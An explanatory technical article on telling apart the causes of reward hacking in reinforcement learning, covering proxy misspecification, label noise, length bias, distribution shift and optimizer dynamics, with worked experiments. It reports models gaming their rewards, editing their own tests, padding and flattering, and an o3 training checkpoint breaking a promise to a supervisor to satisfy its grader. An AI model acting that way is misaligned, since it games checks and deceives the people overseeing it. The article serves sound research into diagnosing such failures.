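# How to test competing causal explanations for an instance of reward hacking

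## What reward hacking is and five explanations for it

Reward hacking is a failure in machine learning in which training raises a system's score while the quality its designers wanted stops improving or gets worse. The builders of a chatbot want helpful and truthful answers, but no program can fully measure helpfulness, so they train on something a program can compute, such as a second network's prediction of which answer people would prefer, or the result of an automatic test. Where this measure differs from the real goal, training can produce behavior that scores well but does little good. In a well-known early case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. In language models, the symptoms include padded answers, flattery, and code that passes its tests without doing its job.

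Developers who find such a case need to know its cause because the fix depends on it, and the behavior alone may not reveal it. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example small enough that the cause can be worked out by arithmetic. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and is meant to reach a goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10, and each step onto an ordinary cell gives −0.1. Two cells, each four steps from the start, are pits that end the run and normally give −10. Jueng changed the pit reward to +5 and trained the agent from ten random seeds. All ten agents ended in a pit, and the same happened with a pit reward of +20.

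The agent values a reward 5% less for each step it has to wait. At the start, the goal is therefore worth $10 \times 0.95^7$ minus about 0.60 in step penalties, or 6.38. A pit with reward $R$ is worth $0.95^3 R$ minus about 0.29, which is 4.0 when the reward is +5 and 16.86 when it is +20. The pit becomes worth more than the goal when $R$ exceeds about 7.77. Jueng also computed the best possible policy for each version of the grid with value iteration, which updates the value of every cell until the values stop changing. At +20, both the computed policy and the trained agents head for the pit. The agents learned exactly what the written reward favors, and the written reward is wrong. At +5, the computed policy still walks to the goal. The agents trained at +5 did badly even by the written reward, because they kept falling into the nearby pit before they had any real experience of the goal.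 Jueng says that he or she first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute the best policy. Investigators therefore have to find the cause by other means, which requires a precise understanding of what training does.

### How training uses a reward

A language model gives a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy is the model in training, viewed as this distribution. The true reward is the quality the designers want, and the proxy reward is the score that training uses in its place.

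In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy comes from people's choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: developers train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The preferences are usually comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the standard link between such choices and a numerical reward $r$, the Bradley-Terry model:

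$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response with a reward one point higher than the other's wins about 73% of comparisons, and one with a reward two points higher wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only differences in reward, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. It also assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences. When they don't, pooling their answers can bias the fitted reward, as Liu and colleagues point out.

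Training then looks for a policy with a high proxy reward that stays fairly close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The objective has an exact solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Because the reward is in the exponent, a small scoring error can produce a large difference in probability. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one by 0.2, then with $\tau = 0.1$ the exact solution makes the overrated response $e^2$, or about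 7.4, times as likely as the other.

Real algorithms only approach that solution. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes responses more likely when they score above a baseline, and the difference between a response's score and the baseline is called its advantage. PPO clips each update to keep the policy from changing abruptly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) computes its baseline from other responses sampled for the same prompt. Best-of-n involves no training. It samples $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, which shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) takes this bound from earlier work. For $n = 16$, the bound is about 1.8.

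For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks each response right or wrong. This removes annotator noise, but the verifier is still a proxy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that answer checkers can misread an answer and usually ignore the steps that led to it, and that unit tests never cover everything a program should do.

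### What counts as reward hacking

The best-known formal definition concerns pairs of reward functions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

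In words, some change of policy increases one reward and decreases the other. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy gives reward only for the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy gives reward for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

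Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. Hackability is still nearly universal, so it is a poor explanation of why a particular training run went wrong. The definition also doesn't cover whether training will move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, and Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, the test is whether the policy that is best by the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

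For diagnosing an instance, a looser definition of reward hacking is more useful, in which the proxy reward rises over a stretch of training while the true reward stays flat or falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a clear example from a legal-reasoning model. Over roughly 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the maximum length the setup allowed.

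This definition doesn't specify a cause, and it is broader than some writers would accept. Jueng reserves "reward hacking" for the pit that gives +20, but the +5 agents also fit the working definition, because their written reward rises as they learn the short way to the pit while they get no better at reaching the goal. Applying the definition also requires measuring the true reward. In practice, as Wahi says, that measurement is imperfect too, whether it comes from expert review, a separate set of tests or something else. If it is too coarse to detect improvement, a flat result is only weak evidence that the agents haven't improved.

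### Five explanations

Misspecification is a systematic gap between the proxy and the true reward that more data of the same kind would not close. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that some hospitals then kept patients queuing in ambulances outside. Recording more waits, or timing them more precisely, would not have helped, because the target left out the wait in the ambulance. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the word more broadly, for any proxy that fails to preserve the true ordering of responses. Their definition also covers random errors, so it does not distinguish a bad target from a badly measured one. The flaw can also lie in the task's environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes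 a faulty scoring rule from an environment with bugs that let an agent bypass the challenge, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy because rules and environment together specify the task.

Estimation noise is error caused by randomness in the labels or by having too few of them, and it shrinks with more of the same data. A restaurant that tops a city's ranking on three reviews probably owes its place partly to luck. Optimization makes this worse, because picking the highest score favors responses whose errors raised their scores. If a hundred responses are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero, the highest score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Noise can therefore produce reward hacking even when the target has no flaw. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which the fitted reward converges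 to the true one with unlimited comparisons, but overoptimization can appear with a finite number. The amount of noise also depends on what the model has to learn from the comparisons. In an example from *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), a model that learns each pair of $K$ responses separately has an upper bound on its error larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$ than a model that gives each response one score, for the same annotation budget.

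A proxy can also correlate imperfectly with the goal because it is misspecified, rather than noisy in this sense. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is often not the best. Measuring everyone's height again would not help, because the proxy omits skill.

A length or formatting bias is a proxy's tendency to give higher scores to longer or more heavily formatted responses of equal quality. The definition specifies equal quality because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. When Thomas and Uminsky wrote, at least 22 US states used automatic essay graders. These relied mainly on features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and they gave high scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*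 (2022) describes how the bias can arise. If informative answers are both better and longer, a reward model can predict people's choices quite well from length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers with no more information. Reward models can also favor other surface features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

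Distribution shift is the difference between the responses developers used to fit the proxy and those the trained policy writes. A gardener may find that plants given a liter of water a day grow taller than plants given half a liter. The rule "more water, more growth" fits all of these plants but fails badly at ten liters. Similarly, a reward model may predict human choices well on ordinary responses and poorly on the strange ones that optimization finds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference in predictive quality between those two sets of responses the reward-model generalization gap. High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule out a large gap if those comparisons also use ordinary responses.

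Optimizer dynamics are effects of the training algorithm itself: its step size, its clipping, the way it normalizes the loss, how widely it explores. A commuter who finds a tolerable route in the first week and never tries another has a perfectly good measure of travel time and still arrives late. The +5 gridworld is the same story. Shang and colleagues work out the mechanism for a simplified policy, with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the plainest version, the quantity that determines a response's probability, its logit, grows at the rate

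$$\pi(y) \times \text{advantage}(y).$$

A mediocre response with probability 0.5 and an advantage of 0.1 gains at a rate of 0.05, the product of the two. An excellent response with probability 0.01 and an advantage of 0.9 gains at 0.009, less than a fifth as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that in this setting, policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO can stall around mediocre responses for arbitrarily long, even when the reward is exactly the true reward.

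### Where the explanations overlap

A case need not fit exactly one of these five explanations. Suppose a model's answers grow longer during training but no better. The annotators may have favored the longer of two equally good answers, in which case more labels from the same people would entrench the bias. Or long answers may have won by chance in a small set of comparisons, in which case more labels would correct the error. Or the reward may not depend on length, and the policy's own loss function may make the answers longer, as one normalization in GRPO can. The term "length bias" describes the behavior in all three cases without identifying its cause.

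Distribution shift depends on the other explanations in a different way. A fixed reward model already has a score for every possible response before training begins, so shift cannot add errors to it and can only bring the policy to responses it already scores wrongly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how shift and reward error combine by splitting a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. While the two parts rise and fall together in the preference data, the reward looks accurate. If they stop doing so in deployment, optimization can shift probability toward responses that are strong only in the spurious part. The paper's appendix gives a two-response example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate. Reward hacking can also occur without shift. As Wahi observes, a proxy can be badly wrong about responses the untrained model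 already gives, and training then only has to make those responses more common.

The optimizer determines which of a proxy's many errors matter. Shang and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting and over a limited stretch of training, if the proxy overrates only responses that the starting policy almost never gives, the policy ends up nearly where the true reward would have taken it. An error can even help, for instance by giving a low score to a common, mediocre response on which training would otherwise have stalled. Two laboratories could use the same flawed reward model and see reward hacking in only one run because they began from different policies or explored differently, so it would be odd to call the reward model the whole cause of the difference.

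An instance of reward hacking therefore often has more than one true explanation. It is more useful to ask which change would have prevented the instance if everything else had stayed the same. This question can have several answers. For example, if a policy went wrong because the reward model overrated long responses and because training pushed the policy toward unusually long ones, removing either condition would have been enough.

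It also shows why a successful repair can mislead. In Jueng's gridworld, restoring the −10 penalty keeps the agent out of the pits whether their reward had been +5 or +20, so an engineer who tried only that would blame the reward in both cases. With enough exploration, the agent would reach the goal at +5 but stay in the pit at +20. An engineer can tell the two cases apart only by testing a change, such as more exploration, that should work if one explanation is right and fail if the other is.

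## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

In such a test, a factor counts as a cause of a particular hack if changing only that factor in a rerun changes the hack. Philosophers call this kind of change an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses theories by Judea Pearl and James Woodward that explain causation in terms of interventions.

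Several factors can satisfy the rule at once, and the rule applies only to one hack in one training setup. For example, a reward model's preference for long answers may cause a hack in one run but make no difference in another where the policy never writes long answers.

Investigators have to decide in advance what to measure, because a change can remove a symptom, such as long answers, without restoring the true reward. They also have to change only one factor, which is hard because most practical changes to a training run alter several.

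### What each explanation predicts

Training the reward model on more labels of the same kind, with its size held fixed, tests whether estimation noise caused the hack. If it did, the hack should shrink or start later. If the cause is a wrong target or the annotators' own taste for long answers, the hack should persist. Asking five more people about the same pairs of responses mainly reduces noise, but collecting new pairs also exposes the reward model to new kinds of response. Using experts instead of crowd workers to get cleaner labels can also change more than the noise, because experts may make fewer mistakes but also want different things.

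Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this test and several others on simulated robots whose true reward they knew. For a robot arm that should reach for a target, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons, and it predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly. The arm trained on this model still hacked it despite the large supply of labels, spinning very fast and succeeding in only 10% of runs. In separate experiments they made the labels worse in four different ways, and the policies got worse too, so an explanation based on label noise can also pass the test. In two of the four, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage.

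Replacing the proxy with the true reward separates optimizer dynamics from the other explanations. If the hack persists, the proxy is not necessary for it. Tien and colleagues trained the same arm on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps, and it succeeded in 83% of runs. They also compared the proxy's scores for the good policy and the bad one, which requires no further training once a good policy is available. The learned reward gave the spinning arm 45.0 and the successful arm 3.4, so the optimizer had found behavior that the proxy rated far above the intended behavior. In Jueng's gridworld with the +5 pit, the same check gives the opposite result, because the written reward is higher for the goal than for the pit.

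With language models, replacing the whole proxy with the true reward is usually possible only in a simulation, where a gold reward model stands in for the true reward. The swap can also disturb the optimizer, because the new reward may have a different scale or give points less often. To find out what is wrong with the proxy, investigators have to repair it piece by piece. In one of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, succeeding in only 4% of runs. With the missing information restored, it succeeded in 97%. A robot with the same restricted view but trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%, so the missing information had harmed the reward model and not the policy.

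Such repairs can all fail even when the proxy is at fault. Another robot was meant to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues gave its reward model more data and more capacity, removed irrelevant inputs, used perfect labels, and let it observe everything the true reward depends on. The robot still could not scratch, though one trained on the true reward succeeded 97% of the time. Performance rose sharply only after they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. An investigator who had stopped one step earlier might have ruled out the reward model because fixing each suspected flaw had not helped.

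The natural test for distribution shift is to collect new labels on the policy's own responses. If shift is responsible, these labels should help more than an equal number of new labels on the old responses. Without that control, an improvement might come only from having more labels. Tien and colleagues compared the accuracy of learned rewards on old and new behavior using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on which situations are counted. On the training data, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean labels, but they were farther from it on the situations the policy reached.

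Another way to test for shift is to keep the policy near the data, but this can introduce a new flaw. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for KL divergence, which they estimated with a second network, the policies did even worse. The researchers attribute this to the extra freedom the second network gave the reward function.

A useful test for optimizer dynamics compares two optimizers at equal KL divergence from the reference policy. Best-of-n is a good comparison for PPO or GRPO because it has no loss function, step size or clipping. If the true reward falls about as much under both, those features of the training algorithm are unlikely to be the cause. The comparison only works at low KL divergence, because best-of-n would need at least 60,000 or so samples per prompt to reach a divergence of 10. Two policies at equal divergence can also produce different responses, for example if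 one has moved toward long answers and the other toward flattery.

A placebo reward, such as a coin flip, tests whether the content of the reward matters. If answers also grow longer under a coin flip, the proxy's scoring did not cause the growth. This can happen, since training on random rewards has raised some models' mathematics scores. Shuffling the real rewards among the responses to each prompt is a better placebo because it keeps their average and spread. However, shuffled rewards don't consistently favor any behavior, so the policy may change less than it did in the original run. If it changes much less, the absence of a hack is weaker evidence that the reward's content matters.

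All of these comparisons need several random seeds. Suppose a hack appears in half of all runs, regardless of what the investigator changes. If the investigator compares one changed run with one unchanged run, the hack will appear only in the unchanged run a quarter of the time, and a useless change will seem to have worked. With five runs on each side, the hack will appear in every unchanged run and no changed run by chance only about once in a thousand tries. Varying the label sample and the training seed separately also helps, because a hack that depends on the label sample suggests noise, while one that depends on the training seed suggests the optimizer. A hack that appears in every run is harder to interpret. All ten of Jueng's agents fell into the +5 pit, although the written reward favored the goal.

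The table gives the expected result of each change if one explanation fully accounts for the symptom. "Persists" and "disappears" refer to the symptom, and the length column assumes that the annotators share the bias.

| Change | Misspecification | Estimation noise | Length or format bias | Distribution shift | Optimizer dynamics | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Persists | Shrinks | Persists | Mostly persists | Persists | Range of responses covered |
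| True reward replaces the proxy | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Persists | Scale and sparsity of the reward |
| Fresh labels on the policy's responses | Persists | Shrinks, as with any extra labels | Persists | Shrinks more than with other labels | Persists | Total number of labels |
| Edits to length or format only | Score steady | Score moves erratically | Score follows the edit | Score may follow the edit only on the policy's responses | Score steady | Tone, grammar, content |
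| Different optimizer at equal KL | Persists | Persists | Persists | Persists if the responses are similar | Changes | Kinds of response reached |
| Placebo reward | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Persists | Distance the policy moves |
| New label samples and training seeds | Recurs | Varies with the labels | Recurs | Recurs if policies drift the same way | May vary with the training seed | Little, if varied separately |

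The table omits two popular changes because they separate the explanations poorly. The first, a length penalty, shortens answers regardless of what made them long. It also rescales the reward. A penalty of 0.001 per word puts a gap of 0.2 between two equally good answers that differ by 200 words, and in the earlier example a gap of that size made one response about seven times as likely as the other. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), fixes for a single bias redirect optimization pressure. The second change, swapping the base model, also changes the prior (the probability of each response before training), so a hack may vanish only because the new model rarely writes the responses that the proxy overrates.

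### Editing one attribute at a time

A reward model may give long answers higher scores because it favors length, or because the long answers in the data happen to be better. Telling these explanations apart requires two versions of the same answer that differ only in length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the second version and corrects for other changes the rewriting introduces.

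Let $W = 1$ if a response has some attribute, such as being long, and $W = 0$ if it does not. For a prompt $X$, let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of a response that are identical except for the attribute. The average treatment effect of the attribute on the reward $R$ is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

The naive alternative is to subtract the average score of the short responses in a dataset from the average score of the long ones. If the long responses also contain fewer typos, this difference includes the reward model's penalty for typos.

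A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions. A language model can write the other, but it tends to tidy the text too. Reber and colleagues show the problem by testing whether starting with a vowel changes a film review's score, which it should not. They added typos to reviews that started with a vowel. The reward model gave one of these a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and that version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero.

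RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) makes this second comparison for every response. If $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, the estimate for a response that starts with $W = 1$ is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

For a response with $W = 0$, the method rewrites it to $W = 1$ and then back to $W = 0$, and again subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it. The average of these differences over all responses estimates the ATE.

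The proof that this works needs two assumptions. Let $\xi$ be the features that rewriting may change by accident, such as typos, and let $Z$ be those it leaves alone, such as the topic. The reward must split into a sum $a(W, Z) + b(\xi)$, so that typos cost the same in long and short answers. The accidental features must also have the same distribution after a rewrite in either direction. The expected value of $\delta$ is then

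$$a(1,Z) + \mathbb{E}[b(\xi)] - a(0,Z) - \mathbb{E}[b(\xi)] = a(1,Z) - a(0,Z),$$

which is the effect of the attribute alone. With a single rewrite, one of the two $b$ terms belongs to the original text instead, typos included, and the terms no longer cancel.

In the vowel experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while RATE stayed near zero. They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and estimated the effect of length on its scores. That effect should be close to zero. As they made long reviews in the dataset more likely to be positive, the naive estimate changed a lot and RATE's did not.

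They then tested leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluations. Developers had built one of the models to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. It had improved less on length by RATE's estimate than by the naive comparison, and it may have begun to penalize complexity.

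The conclusion about length deserves some caution, because length fits the assumptions less well than an opening vowel does. A language model has to invent material to lengthen an answer and discard material to shorten one, and these different accidental changes may affect quality. If a detailed answer is cut down and then expanded again, the added text may be padding where the original had useful facts. RATE then measures the effect of GPT-4o's way of adding length, which may not match what a policy learns in training. Reber and colleagues also estimate separate effects for responses that start with the attribute and those that start without it, and these can differ substantially. When a policy's short answers have grown long, the effect of lengthening short answers is more relevant.

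A simpler control avoids rewriting. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) takes two answers to one question and pairs them with an unrelated question. Two explanations of photosynthesis, one long and one short, are equally useless to someone asking about income tax, so if a reward model scored the long one clearly higher, that would suggest it was responding to style. The paper labels such pairs as ties and uses them to train reward models, but they could also serve as a test.

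Edits can also test whether an explanation is right or only sounds right. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o why a reward model had scored one response above another. For each proposed reason, they added the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Only 35% to 38% of the reasons passed both tests, depending on the reward model. Requiring both partly guards against rewrites that also tidy the response. If every rewrite raises the score a little, the addition test becomes too easy to pass, but the removal test becomes harder.

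These methods all test the reward model, but they do not show whether its bias caused a particular hack. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects a policy trained on it. To establish whether the bias caused the hack, an investigator still has to remove the bias and retrain the policy.

### Setting two beliefs against each other

Some explanations concern what the model has learned to pursue. A coding model that edits its own tests may have picked up a narrow habit, or it may do whatever it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The two possibilities can look identical in training. In July 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI tested for the second by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring how much its behavior changed to match (Højmark,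 Scheurer et al., *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about the grader by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information, because the trained model might have imitated the behavior. Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model starts using them. The model may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like list comprehensions too, an effect the researchers call belief transfer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post about the study, adds a third possibility, that the training may just have made list comprehensions more salient.

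Belief transfer was a problem in practice. Højmark and colleagues built models that each tried to please one known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). When they gave these models documents about a single party's preference, the models' behavior shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model trained to please the leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and used list comprehensions.

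Their solution was to put the parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and that another party $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $\mathrm{rate}$ is the share of outputs with feature $f$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{rate}(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Both copies have read about both features, so salience alone should not produce a gap. A model that used $f$ only to serve users would not follow the grader when the documents say users want the opposite. Højmark and colleagues also matched the amount, variety and tone of the documents about each party, and used a fictional European law as a control because it should have little effect on a coding model. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party that each of the three specially trained models served. On three other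 sets of tasks, the results for the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader over the user.

They then applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish the task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

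The early checkpoint also shows why the two copies should be compared with each other rather than with the original model. Both kinds of document lowered its rate of broken promises well below the original model's, probably because both contained so much discussion of honesty. A before-and-after comparison would have suggested that a grader who rewards finishing by any means makes the model more honest.

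In tests of coding style, the gap in the grader's favor grew over training, while gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the gap grew only because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better. The evidence comes from one training run, however, and fine-tuning may have changed the models in ways nobody checked. It also concerns a general tendency, so to show that beliefs about the grader caused a specific hack, an investigator would have to change those beliefs and see whether that hack went away.

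### When two factors interact

*Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a test environment for reward hacking, describes how hacking can emerge from the interaction of an imperfect reward and enough optimization pressure. In such a case, changing one factor at a time can give a misleading picture. Consider a model whose answers experts rate on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers here are invented. Before training, the average rating is 60. The developers can use a reward model that overrates long answers or a corrected one, and they can train lightly or heavily. The average ratings after training are:

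| | Light training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward model | 64 | 66 |
| Length-biased reward model | 63 | 48 |

The hack is in the bottom right cell, where the rating has fallen to 48. One team corrects the reward model, keeps the heavy training and gets 66, so it concludes that the biased reward lowered the rating by 18 points. Another team keeps the biased reward, trains lightly and gets 63, so it concludes that heavy training lowered the rating by 15 points. Both experiments are sound, and both factors are causes of this hack. But the two effects add up to 33 points, while changing both factors together raises the rating by only 16, so the damage can't be divided into a share for each factor.

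A third team starts from the healthy run in the top left cell and adds one suspected cause at a time. The biased reward lowers the rating by 1 point, and heavy training raises it by 2. These results show that neither factor alone is enough to produce the hack under those conditions. The team would be wrong to conclude that neither factor matters, because the first two teams' experiments show that the hack needed both.

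The size of the interaction is the effect of the biased reward under heavy training minus its effect under light training:

$$(48 - 66) - (63 - 64) = -17.$$

Measuring the interaction requires all four cells and more runs than measuring a single effect. If each average has an independent standard error of 3 points, the interaction has a standard error of 6, because it combines the errors of four averages. The 17-point interaction would then be a little under three standard errors from zero.

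The two causes call for different decisions from the developers. Training lightly prevents the hack but leaves the biased reward model in place, which can cause problems when someone trains for longer. Correcting the reward model also prevents the hack, and gives the highest rating of the four.

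## Falling true quality in a simulation with a known true reward

When a policy is optimized against a learned reward model for long enough, the true reward often rises and then falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first systematic measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring the whole curve with human judges would have taken too many labels, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better, so no label was wrong. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

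One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy selected the best of 10 answers, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it selected the best of 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34.

Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is approximately

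$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. In both formulas $\alpha$ drives the early rise and $\beta$ the later fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. The other formula can't hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

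The true reward fell under both methods, so the fall does not require features unique to reinforcement learning, such as clipping. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than the other method to produce the same rise and fall. The two curves looked more alike when the true reward was plotted against the proxy reward instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

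Changing the proxy had a large effect. With the policy and the data held fixed, larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the true reward fell more slowly. With the reward model held at 12 million parameters, training on more comparisons gave higher gold scores that fell less, though the trend didn't fit a simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. More data also means more training steps, so Gao and colleagues checked whether the extra steps explained the improvement. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

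Changing the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold reward, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping earlier would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

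### What pure noise predicts

Every learned proxy contains some error, and random error might seem enough to explain the fall. Let $V$ be the true reward of a randomly sampled response, $\varepsilon$ an independent error with mean zero, and $U = V + \varepsilon$ the proxy reward. Suppose that $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are both normally distributed with the same variance. If a response has a proxy reward 4 points above average, nothing distinguishes the part that came from quality from the part that came from error, so on average each accounts for half. The expected true reward is 2 points above average. When the variances differ, the shares are proportional to them:

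$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,\big(u - \mathbb{E}[V]\big).$$

The fraction is smaller than 1, so the true reward rises less than the proxy reward. But the fraction is positive and does not depend on $u$, so the true reward never stops rising. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 100 responses has an average proxy reward about 3.5 points above the mean and an average true reward about 1.8 above it. For the best of 10,000, these averages are about 5.4 and 2.7 above the mean. Harmless noise alone would therefore widen the gap between the proxy and true rewards, so only a fall in the true reward needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues derived the same formula and concluded that explaining their results required either a different kind of noise or something besides noise.

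The argument doesn't depend much on the normal distribution. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the true reward under best-of-n never falls as $n$ grows if the error is independent and has a log-concave density, as a normal error does. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, the true reward levels off.

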